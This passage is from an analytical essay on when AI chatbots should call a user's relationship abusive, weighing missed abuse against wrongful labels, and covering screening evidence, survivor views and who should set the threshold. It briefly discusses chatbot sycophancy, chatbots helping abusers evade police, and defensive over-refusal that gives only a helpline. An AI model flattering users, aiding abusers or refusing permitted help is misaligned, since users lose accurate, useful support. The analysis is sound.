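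In June 2025, NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* warned that a court had ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including deleted and temporary chats, for a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. The order stopped applying to new chats that September, but it showed that an unrelated lawsuit can override a company's privacy policy.

The worked example treated a question about fear as almost harmless, but Carla's answer adds to a record that her boyfriend might find or his lawyer might try to obtain. That risk weakens the case for asking more questions, though probably not by enough to justify leaving her without a warning. It is a good reason to ask only for details that would change the reply, and not for names or addresses.

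### Two meanings of "believe survivors"

Survivors often expect people to doubt them, and some have good reason. One woman in the Finnish study said that people had "hushed up" her account and told her things would be all right. A response like that can discourage a woman from telling anyone else.

"Start by Believing", a campaign that End Violence Against Women International launched in 2011, asks friends and professionals to respond to a disclosure of sexual assault by saying "I believe you". A chatbot can follow this rule for how to treat someone and still take base rates into account. If the chance of abuse is 43%, it can take a woman's account seriously, avoid cross-examining her and ask whether she is safe, all without reaching a conclusion about her boyfriend. It can also believe what she reports without deciding that it amounts to abuse. For example, everything Anna says about the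 birthday dinner may be true, but the event she describes is a row.

The slogan can also mean that the person she accuses is guilty, and that meaning does conflict with base rates. In 2014 the inspectorate of police in England and Wales recommended that forces always presume a victim is telling the truth. That year a London detective publicly described Carl Beech's allegations of child abuse and murder by public figures as "credible and true". Beech had invented them, and in 2019 a court jailed him for 18 years. Richard Henriques, a retired judge who reviewed the investigation, recommended that police drop the presumption and investigate with an open mind. The case was extraordinary and did not involve partner violence, but the police had treated a rule about how to listen to an accuser as if it were a finding that the accusations were true.

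Advocates often reply that false reports are rare. David Lisak and colleagues (2010) examined 136 reports of sexual assault at an American university and classified 8 of them, or 6%, as false. That is a good reason not to greet a disclosure with suspicion. But it is weak evidence of how often a chatbot will wrongly call a relationship abusive, because a chatbot can make that mistake when no one has lied.

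Believing everyone also leads to fewer errors in a shelter than in a chatbot. If 95 of every 100 women who come to a shelter have an abusive partner, a worker who assumes they all do will be wrong about 5. A chatbot that made the same assumption about the 140 women who sent the phone message would be wrong about 80.

### When the chatbot can't tell who is speaking

Controlling partners also ask for help. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, 54 of the 193 questions looked as if would-be abusers had written them, including one that asked for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. The researchers chose the questions to cover many kinds of abuse, so this proportion isn't the rate among real users.

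Most cases are less obvious than a request for spyware. Take the message in which Carla's boyfriend complained that she hides her phone and that he felt manipulated. These are some possible replies to him and to other men who send the same message:

| Reply | His girlfriend is abusive | Neither partner is abusive | He is the controlling partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds painful. What happens when you two disagree?" | Helps him explain | Helps him explain | Does little harm |
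| "She's emotionally abusing you." | Correct | Wrong label | Wrong label, and misses his abuse of her |
| "Here's how to see her messages." | Could put him in more danger | Damages trust | Helps him control her |

A chatbot should therefore adopt the first meaning of "believe survivors" and address the user's distress and safety without treating the absent partner as guilty. However, a frightened woman may read "I've only heard your side" as disbelief. The chatbot can avoid some of that by judging the behaviour she describes. For example, it can say "Nobody should hit you for seeing a friend", which is true whoever is writing and doesn't sound like doubt.

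Some advocates already try to treat callers decently without letting callers' descriptions of themselves settle who is the abuser. In a same-sex couple, gender doesn't indicate who is controlling whom, and both partners may ask to join the same survivors' group. So the Northwest Network, a Seattle organisation for LGBT survivors, looks at the context, intent and effect of each partner's behaviour before it offers a service. In Britain, the charity Respect runs a helpline for abused men and trains workers to recognise when a man who says he is a victim is the abuser.

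*A design justice approach* (2024) describes another option, which is to offer information to victims, bystanders and perpetrators. Umibot, an Australian chatbot about intimate images shared without consent, does this. The approach is easier when the subject is a specific act, because someone who controls a partner may not know or admit that the information for perpetrators applies to them.

### Specialised chatbots, or none

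In the United States, NNEDV tells advocates never to use an unspecialised chatbot in place of a human advocate, partly because false reassurance could delay a survivor from seeking help. NNEDV also calls automated assessment of a survivor's risk "dangerous and unethical". NOVA's *Trauma-Informed Prompt Guide for Generative AI Tools* (2026) tells victim services staff to use AI only for internal tasks such as drafting, and not to rely on it for assessment or advice.

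The advice to survivors is softer. NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* (November 2025) explains the risks and leaves the choice to the reader. Wong's *Using AI Safely in Survivor Advocacy* (2026), written for a Canadian network of shelters, similarly says that survivors have a right to technology and may choose AI, but that staff shouldn't add to the risk. Forbidding chatbots would seem inconsistent with these organisations' wish for survivors to make their own decisions.

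The National Domestic Violence Hotline put a chatbot called Ruth on its website. The Hotline says general chatbots such as ChatGPT can do harm because they aren't "trauma-informed", meaning designed with the effects of trauma in mind. Ruth comes from The Parasol Cooperative, a nonprofit run by survivors, advocates and technologists. In a five-week pilot, people started nearly 8,000 chats with Ruth, more than nine times as many as the Hotline had expected, and 78% of users rated its responses as helpful. One user wrote that she had been too afraid to talk to a person.

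The pilot shows that many people want this kind of help, but it doesn't show whether Ruth recognised abuse correctly or made anyone safer, since people can like bad advice. *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested Ruth alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and three other specialised chatbots, and concluded that none matched what a trained advocate would offer. It still recommends improving Ruth and putting it on more organisations' websites.

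Specialised chatbots differ less from general ones than their label suggests, because they can run on the same models. When researchers tested Ruth and its competitor Aimee on technology abuse, Ruth ran on Claude and Aimee on GPT. A specialised service can add better instructions, safeguards and privacy rules, but it may still miss what the underlying model misses.

Chayn, a charity that supports survivors in many countries, launched a chatbot called Little Window in 2017 to help people search its website. The bot had a cat mascot and told users that it wasn't human. *Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors*, by Hussain and Spencer, explains that people in distress still used it as a crisis service, and it often failed to understand them. Chayn closed it in 2020, and Hussain and Spencer give "Don't do it" as their general advice to anyone planning a similar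 chatbot.

Their argument is partly out of date, since current models understand untidy language far better than Little Window did. But more fluent models don't correct users' belief that they are talking to a person, and could strengthen it. *Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) describes a later Chayn tool, Survivor AI, which launched in 2025 and helps people ask websites to remove intimate images. Chayn deliberately made it non-conversational.

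In Britain, Refuge launched a chatbot to help women deal with abuse carried out through technology (Refuge, 2020). The organisation now also warns about abusers who use AI. CARE reports that research by Refuge with Durham and Swansea universities found chatbots could help abusers evade the police. This finding supports refusing some requests, but it doesn't settle how suspicious a chatbot should be of a partner described by a worried user.

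### What survivors say about chatbots

The Finnish survivors thought a machine wouldn't belittle them as some professionals had. One wanted a computer to score the risk automatically, so that her case didn't depend on somebody's opinion. NNEDV rejects automated scoring because such systems have a record of bias and error. The survivor's experience explains why she wanted it, but the British and Spanish police scores support NNEDV's position.

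Survivors also wanted human contact. One said that a victim wouldn't necessarily feel heard by a program. The five survivors did peer support work for the organisations that had selected them, and the interviews took place in 2023, so they can't represent everyone who now asks ChatGPT a question.

Lombard, Butterby and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, report on survivors' views from the same European project. They conclude that a chatbot could help but could also do harm if governments treated it as a substitute for preventing abuse. Butterby and Lombard (2024) want funding for chatbots to come on top of funding for women's services. Funding for services also matters for the threshold, because a helpline number does much less good if nobody has time to answer.

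Advocates and survivors may also differ over tone. Research summarised by Sex and Psychology found that participants preferred warm replies, like those of a trusted friend. Chayn avoids that style because it could make people dependent on the software or give them a false sense of safety.

### Who should say the word "abuse" first

Hussain and Spencer report that survivors rarely type "I am facing domestic abuse". They are more likely to ask "Why does my husband hurt me?" or how to win over a mother-in-law. Some advocates would wait for a woman to find her own word for what is happening, because a label she isn't ready for can feel like another person telling her what her life means.

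Survivors in Finland gave a good argument against waiting. "We victims are terribly skilled at not seeing the problem as big," one said, and she thought AI could be useful early on. Another wished someone had told her years ago "what's right and what's wrong". The makers of Aimee agree, and designed it to help survivors recognise abuse, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. But all these survivors turned out to be right about their partners, and the study wouldn't include someone who regrets that a friend called an ordinary relationship abusive.

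Naming the behaviour, as in the graded reply to Carla, is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the chatbot noticing the behaviour. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked three mental health support workers to set standards for replies to a user who mentions signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse while asking for everyday help. Under these standards, a model could suggest support and finish the task if the concern was milder, but had to stop and deal with the concern if it was serious.

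| Models | Met the standard when five signs came in one message | When the same signs were spread over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The figures combine all three subjects, so the rates for abuse alone may differ. The drop is still worrying, because coercive control often comes out in passing remarks. But all nine scenarios included signs of trouble, so the test doesn't show how often the better models would alarm Anna.

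### Women, men and same-sex couples

The National Centre for Domestic Violence describes Women's Aid as the national charity working to end domestic abuse "against women and children". Supporters of Women's Aid argue that describing abuse in gender-neutral terms hides who suffers the most severe violence and who dies. The ManKind Initiative, a British charity for male victims, argues that describing it as abuse against women and children leaves men thinking that help isn't for them. The official survey for England and Wales estimated that 1.6 million women and 712,000 men experienced domestic abuse, including abuse by relatives, in the year to March 2024.

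Emily Douglas and Denise Hines (2011) surveyed 302 American men who had sought help after violence by a female partner. Many said domestic violence services had turned them away or suspected them of being the abuser. The researchers recruited men partly through websites about men's issues, whose users may be more likely to have had bad experiences.

Galop, a British charity for LGBT+ victims, deals with forms of control that general lists of abusive behavior may miss, such as a threat to reveal a partner's sexuality to family or an employer. A chatbot that accounts only for abuse between a husband and wife might treat that threat as gossip.

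English law has tried to accommodate both views. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 defines abuse without reference to gender, but requires official guidance to take into account that most victims are female. A chatbot could do something similar by asking men and women the same questions and referring each to a helpline that will take their call. Some models find abuse less often when the partner is a woman, and wording that assumes victims are female could make that worse.

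### The critics' case

Family therapists have worried about one-sided accounts since long before chatbots. William Doherty, a family therapist at the University of Minnesota, has argued that a therapist who sees only one spouse can undermine a marriage by accepting that spouse's version of the other. Many family therapists instead look for a cycle in which, for example, he sulks because she withdraws and she withdraws because he sulks. Such a cycle could describe Anna's bad week well.

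Advocates reply that the same approach can imply that Carla is partly responsible for her boyfriend's control. Michele Bograd, herself a family therapist, made this criticism in 1984. Many advocates also reject couples therapy when there is violence, because speaking frankly in a joint session carries the same risk as speaking frankly at home.

Advice against couples therapy is too broad if it covers every kind of violence. Sandra Stith and colleagues (2004) treated couples after screening out the most severe cases. Six months later, men had been violent again in 25% of the couples treated in groups, compared with 66% of an untreated comparison group. The result is tentative because the comparison group had only nine couples. It also depends on first screening each partner separately, which a chatbot can't do.

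Others object that, in fairness to the accused, Anna's boyfriend deserves a chance to answer before anyone calls him an abuser. Advocates reply that a private conversation isn't a trial, and that making a woman prove her case or ask for his side may put her in danger. Next Step, an American domestic violence centre, does share one of the critics' worries, and warns survivors that a chatbot may be designed to agree with them.

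The advocates are right that nobody needs proof to leave a relationship. That doesn't justify a chatbot calling the partner abusive without good evidence, because the label is a claim about him. But the two sides disagree less than it seems, since a woman can leave whether or not the label applies. For example, Beth can leave her boyfriend because she is sick of him reading her messages, and a chatbot can help her leave without deciding whether he is abusive.

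## Who should set the threshold, and on what evidence

The 60% threshold for telling a woman "this is abuse" came from invented figures for how much good and harm the statement does. Research could replace some of those figures. But no study can establish how many wrong labels are acceptable for each woman who gets help, and any answer a chatbot gives to the phone message depends on some judgment about that.

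### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the risk of error when someone accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
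4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner concluded that scientists can't do their job without making value judgments. People rightly want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in 1956. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. The same polio vaccine might go to children or to pets, so whoever tests it can't choose one standard of proof that suits every use. A chatbot that followed this view would put the chance of abuse at, say, 43% and let the user decide what to do.

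Rudner had already considered this, and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a claim about what the probability is. That isn't very convincing, because someone can be 43% sure of something without accepting any further claim. Heather Douglas gave a better reply in 2000, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver in different years counted different numbers of tumours. When a slide was borderline, they had to choose which mistake to risk before anyone calculated a probability. Beth's relationship, in which one partner checks the other's phone but there is no fear, is like a borderline slide. Whoever labels cases like hers affects the probabilities that a model later produces.

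Giving the user a probability isn't neutral either. "There's a 43% chance that your boyfriend is abusive" is a warning, and the boyfriend would take it as an accusation if he read it. The developer still has to decide when the AI should mention the number. Gemini flagged abuse about twice as often as GPT in the same Reddit posts, so Google and OpenAI have each released a model with its own threshold, whether or not anyone there chose it.

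Jeffrey's objection does suggest a sensible division of labour, in which one group estimates how likely abuse is and another decides what that likelihood justifies. Being good at estimating the likelihood doesn't give anyone a special right to make that decision.

### Similar evidence, opposite advice

Health authorities have had this argument over screening for partner violence. None of the three trials that compared screening with no screening found a clear reduction in violence, but the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening women of reproductive age. The task force renewed its grade B for this recommendation in June 2025, meaning it is moderately certain of a moderate net benefit.

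The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS, came to the opposite conclusion in April 2026. According to its *Partner violence*, there is too little evidence that screening would reduce violence or improve health, and so little new research has appeared that the committee will stop reviewing the subject regularly. NICE, which writes guidelines for the NHS, nevertheless advises trained staff in some services to ask about abuse routinely.

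In 2013, WHO advised against asking all women about abuse, and BIGG-REC, a database of health guidelines, lists that advice as maintained. The advice may change, since WHO's *Call for input from victim-survivors of violence against women* (2026) announces an update. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Domestic Abuse 2013* (2016) rates the 2013 US guideline as high quality but doesn't recommend using it in Canada, because the evidence doesn't justify routine screening.

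*Consistency and sources of divergence in recommendations on screening with questionnaires* (Thombs, Saadat and colleagues, 2017) examined the reasons for such disagreements by comparing 22 recommendations from the US, UK and Canadian bodies on conditions such as depression, alcohol misuse and partner violence. The US body favoured screening in four cases, and in each case the British body, the Canadian body or both had advised against it. The British and Canadian bodies had never recommended screening with questionnaires for any condition. So the split seems to reflect general attitudes to evidence more than beliefs about partner violence.

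| | USPSTF | WHO | UK NSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence of benefit** | Accepts studies of test accuracy and of later support | Wants screening itself to show a benefit | Wants screening itself to show a benefit |
| **Harm** | Two trials in women found none | Worries about safety, and about repeated questions that lead to no help | Points to a lack of evidence |
| **Staff time and money** | Leaves them out | Counts them, especially where services are scarce | Counts them |

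The American argument for screening is that questionnaires can find abused women and programmes with repeated visits have reduced violence, so screening followed by such a programme should help. But those programmes worked for women who were pregnant or had just given birth, while the recommendation covers all women of reproductive age. Following it despite that gap could waste clinicians' time, but waiting for a trial of screening and the programme together could withhold something useful, perhaps for decades.

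In *Should Health Professionals Screen All Women for Domestic Violence?* (2004), Ann Taket argued that clinicians should ask all women about abuse, and Nadine Wathen and Harriet MacMillan disagreed. Taket wrote that they differed over "how much evidence we need, and of what type". The two sides also emphasized different outcomes. Taket compared asking about abuse to asking about smoking, and valued making women feel less alone and changing attitudes to abuse. Wathen and MacMillan gave more weight to the care that clinicians could have provided in the same time, and to the danger if a partner finds out that a woman has disclosed abuse before she is ready.

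Some of the disagreement is harder to defend. Wathen, MacGregor and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the uptake and framing of research evidence on universal screening*, found 112 publications that cited the Ontario trial. Some dismissed its finding of no benefit because of flaws in the method, but accepted its finding of no harm. Wathen and colleagues also argue that, under the US panel's own rules, a trial of that quality that found no benefit would normally have led the panel to recommend against screening or judge the evidence insufficient. Wathen and co-author MacMillan had worked on the trial and had long opposed universal screening, so they weren't neutral. They are still right about the inconsistency, because women dropping out of a trial can hide harm as easily as benefit.

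Douglas's work helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. Values can properly affect how much evidence someone demands, but they are no reason to believe a convenient result. A developer may decide to tolerate wrongly calling many relationships abusive in order to miss less abuse, but it should not assume that such errors are rare because it would like them to be.

The health authorities disagree less in practice than their headline recommendations suggest. WHO allows routine questions about abuse in pregnancy if staff have training, privacy and somewhere to refer women, and the American evidence is also best for pregnant women. The authorities mainly disagree about women who aren't pregnant and show no signs of abuse. Outsiders can work this out because the authorities publish their reasons, but nobody has published the reasons for a chatbot's threshold.

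### Who could decide

Six groups have some claim to set the threshold for a chatbot.

| | What they know | Right to decide | Interests | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | How the model behaves, but little about what happens to users | Weak, since nobody chose them for this | Avoiding lawsuits and keeping users | Courts and customers |
| **Clinicians** | Signs of abuse, and how people react to questions | Good on health, weaker on blame | Avoiding criticism for a missed case | Professional bodies |
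| **Survivor organisations** | How control works, and which replies are dangerous | Strong for survivors, weak for people wrongly accused | Finding abuse and funding services | Members and funders |
| **Regulators** | Little at first | Strong, if a law gives them the job | Avoiding scandal | Ministers, legislators and courts |
| **A representative public panel** | Little until experts brief it | Strong on values | Few | Almost nobody |
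| **The user** | Her own life | Strong for herself, weak for her partner | Her own | She lives with the result |

Liability gives developers a reason to warn too often. If a chatbot reassures a woman and her partner then injures her, she has an obvious grievance and may be able to sue. Anna's boyfriend may never find out what the chatbot wrote about him, and suing would be difficult if he did. ChatGPT once falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The host sued, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the reply.

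Doctors face similar incentives. In a 2005 study, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties where lawsuits are common. They found that 93% practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, and that 42% had restricted their practice, for example by avoiding complicated patients. These are doctors' own reports, from a state where malpractice insurance was very expensive. A chatbot could do both by giving everyone a helpline number and refusing to discuss anything else.

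Developers also want people to keep using their products, and users like replies that agree with them. That pushes a model towards confirming what the user already believes, whether she thinks her boyfriend may be abusive or that everything is her fault. Neither pressure has much to do with how much a reply helps or harms the couple.

Clinicians and survivor organisations are much better placed to estimate that good and harm. WHO's current update puts survivors in the group that will review the evidence and provides an anonymous questionnaire for others. Experts disagree, though. The group behind WHO's 2013 advice had to vote on universal screening, and its chair stood aside for that discussion because of a publicly stated position. A company that assembles a panel of advisers could take the same precaution.

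Regulators can force companies to publish information they would rather withhold, but regulators are vulnerable to political pressure. rdnewsNOW's *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force* (2026) reports that Canada suspended its preventive health task force in March 2025, after a row over the task force's decision not to recommend breast screening for women under 50. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *New National Advisory Committee to support preventive health care in Canada* (2026) announced a replacement in June 2026. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled that the health secretary can remove members of the US task force at will, three days after that task force published its 2025 advice on partner violence. Ministers should be able to replace experts who do the job badly, but they might also replace experts who set an unpopular threshold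 for good reasons.

A user can reasonably choose how blunt the chatbot should be with her. Letting her set how likely abuse must be before the chatbot mentions it is a worse idea, because a woman who blames herself might turn the warnings off, and a boyfriend who reads her phone could turn them off without her knowing.

### Who speaks for the absent partner

The British consultation shows how easily the accused can go unrepresented. UK NSC's *Screening for intimate partner violence* (2026) lists the 23 organisations that the committee contacted. They were mostly medical bodies and charities for victims and families, and none seems to specifically represent people wrongly called abusive. The committee received only four responses, one of them from the ManKind Initiative, the charity for male victims. The list of organisations is reasonable for a programme that asks patients about their own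 experiences, but it would be too narrow for a chatbot that judges its users' partners.

One problem with inviting groups for accused people is that some of their members will be guilty. Family therapists and family lawyers would be useful, since many of them have heard both partners' accounts. But an innocent partner's interests should count even if nobody at the meeting represents them.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested in 1953 that people should judge a social arrangement as if they had an equal chance of being anyone it affects. A panel member would then imagine that she could be Carla, Anna or Anna's boyfriend. This test supports counting harm to the boyfriend equally with harm to the woman. In the earlier example, doing so raised the threshold for "this is abuse" to 60%, from 33% when only the harm to the woman counted.

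Public panels have done comparable work. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise it on value judgments, such as whether a patient's age should affect treatment. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Those principles were general, and weighing missed abuse against wrongly calling a relationship abusive is a harder question.

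People can answer such questions, but they may disagree widely. In 2000 Lisa Schwartz and colleagues asked 479 American women how many false alarms from mammograms were acceptable for each life saved. Sixty-three percent considered 500 or more reasonable, and 37% would have accepted 10,000 or more. A panel on relationship advice should therefore hear evidence and debate before answering, and publish the spread of its members' views along with the average.

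It is probably best to split the work. Clinicians and survivor organisations can estimate what each reply achieves, and a public panel can decide how to weigh the two errors. The developer can measure how often the model makes each error and build in the resulting thresholds, while a regulator makes sure the developer publishes all this. Allegheny County's openness about its child protection score is a useful precedent.

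### One threshold for everyone?

In this invented example, a chatbot asks 2,000 people the same follow-up question and sorts their answers into worrying, mixed and reassuring. Half belong to a group in which 30% have an abusive partner, and half to a group in which 10% do. Abused people give the same mix of answers in both groups, and so do people without an abusive partner.

| Answer | Abusive / not abusive, 30% group | Chance of abuse | Abusive / not abusive, 10% group | Chance of abuse |
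|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 180 / 70 | 72% | 60 / 90 | 40% |
| Mixed | 90 / 210 | 30% | 30 / 270 | 10% |
| Reassuring | 30 / 420 | 7% | 10 / 540 | 2% |

At the 20% threshold for naming a warning sign and offering a helpline, the chatbot warns people in the first group who give worrying or mixed answers. It misses 10% of the abused people in that group and wrongly warns 40% of the others. In the second group, it warns only people who give worrying answers, so it misses 40% of the abused people and wrongly warns 10% of the others. The threshold is the same for both groups, but an abused person in the second group is four times as likely to go without a warning.

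The developer could equalise the error rates by warning only people with worrying answers. It would then miss 40% of the abuse in both groups and wrongly warn 10% of the people who aren't being abused. But 300 people in the first group would get no warning despite a 30% chance of abuse, which is above the threshold.

Better questions would shrink this conflict without removing it. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved versions of a general result about fairness. Part of it follows from a simple identity:

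share of non-abusive cases wrongly flagged = odds of abuse in the group × (wrong flags / correct flags) × sensitivity

If a test has the same sensitivity in two groups and the same ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, it must wrongly flag a larger share of the non-abusive cases in the group with more abuse, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

Using the same threshold for men and women seems fairer than equalizing their error rates, because two people with the same chance of being abused get the same reply. But abused people in a lower-risk group can still fairly complain that their abuse is more likely to be missed. Asking everyone the same question helps, since it takes little time and lets each person supply facts that matter more than the group average.

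It is less clear that the chatbot should use group averages at all. US surveys find similar overall rates of partner violence for women and men, but USPSTF reports that 32.5% of women and 24.6% of men have experienced severe physical violence from a partner, and 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men have been stalked. A chatbot can ask about injuries and stalking directly, and the answers are more informative than knowing that the user is a woman.

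The case for ignoring averages is stronger for ethnicity. In the same US figures, 54% of Black women and 27% of Asian or Pacific Islander women report partner violence during their lives. A model that started from those rates would need less evidence to call a Black woman's partner abusive than to call an Asian woman's partner abusive. Lifetime figures are weak evidence about a current partner, and some groups may be less willing to disclose abuse in a survey. Even with perfect figures, it would be unfair to judge a man by what other women's partners did.

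Thresholds can reasonably vary from place to place when the same reply has different consequences. Offering a helpline does little good where none exists, and a warning that a relative may read does more harm where families punish women for complaining. Local approval of possessive men isn't a good reason for a higher threshold, because losing her friends harms a woman even if her neighbours find her partner's possessiveness romantic. The differences between languages in the apology-letter test look like a result of uneven training rather than a considered adjustment to local conditions.

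### What developers should measure and publish

A developer would need five kinds of evidence to defend a threshold, and most of it doesn't seem to exist in public.

| Evidence | What developers publish now |
|---|---|
| Matched cases of abusive and ordinary relationships | Apparently none for partner abuse |
| Separate judgments from several kinds of expert and from survivors | OpenAI has reported how often clinicians agreed about mental health replies, but not about abuse |
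| Rates of both errors | Anthropic reports sycophancy in relationship advice, which can lead to either error |
| Weights for the two errors | Apparently none |
| Follow-up of users | Apparently none on what happened after relationship advice |

Companies already report how often their models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones, so it wouldn't be unusual to ask them to publish how often their models miss abuse and how often they wrongly call a relationship abusive.

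The matched cases should differ only in details that matter, as Anna's and Carla's do, and should include each partner's account. Clinicians, advocates, family therapists and survivors should judge the cases separately before discussing them. If half the judges call Beth's boyfriend abusive, their disagreement is useful, and the developer shouldn't reduce it to a single "correct" answer. The judges should also include people who left a partner over a label they now think was wrong, because they have experience the others lack.

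The evaluation needs enough cases for each language and each gender. If an adviser misses 10% of 300 abusive cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. The developer should report errors separately for questions, warnings and plain verdicts.

Written cases still depend on somebody's opinion of an invented couple. Researchers could get closer to the truth by recruiting real couples, interviewing each partner alone, and having one of them describe a recent argument to a chatbot. This would give the first decent estimate of how often a model calls a harmless partner abusive. It would work best for ordinary relationships, and would measure missed abuse less accurately, because researchers would have to exclude couples for whom taking part could be dangerous.

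Follow-up is the most important part and the riskiest. Screening researchers have often only counted the cases they found. UK NSC's *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (2025) found only ten relevant studies published since late 2018, and most measured only detection or referral. Developers could easily make the same mistake by only counting how often a chatbot mentions a helpline.

A better study would ask users months later whether they had sought help, whether a partner had seen the chat, whether they felt safer and whether they still agreed with the reply. It should include people who got no warning, so that it can find missed abuse. An invitation to a "survey about advice from AI" would reveal less to a controlling partner than one that mentions violence. Users should choose how and when researchers contact them, be able to leave the survey instantly, and have a trained person to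 talk to if they disclose danger. The researchers should ideally be independent of the company, and they should keep the answers separate from users' accounts.

The company should keep some test cases private, perhaps with an outside auditor, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. It has less reason to hide the thresholds. A controlling man might use them to work out how to get his girlfriend called abusive, but he can already reword his message until he gets that answer.
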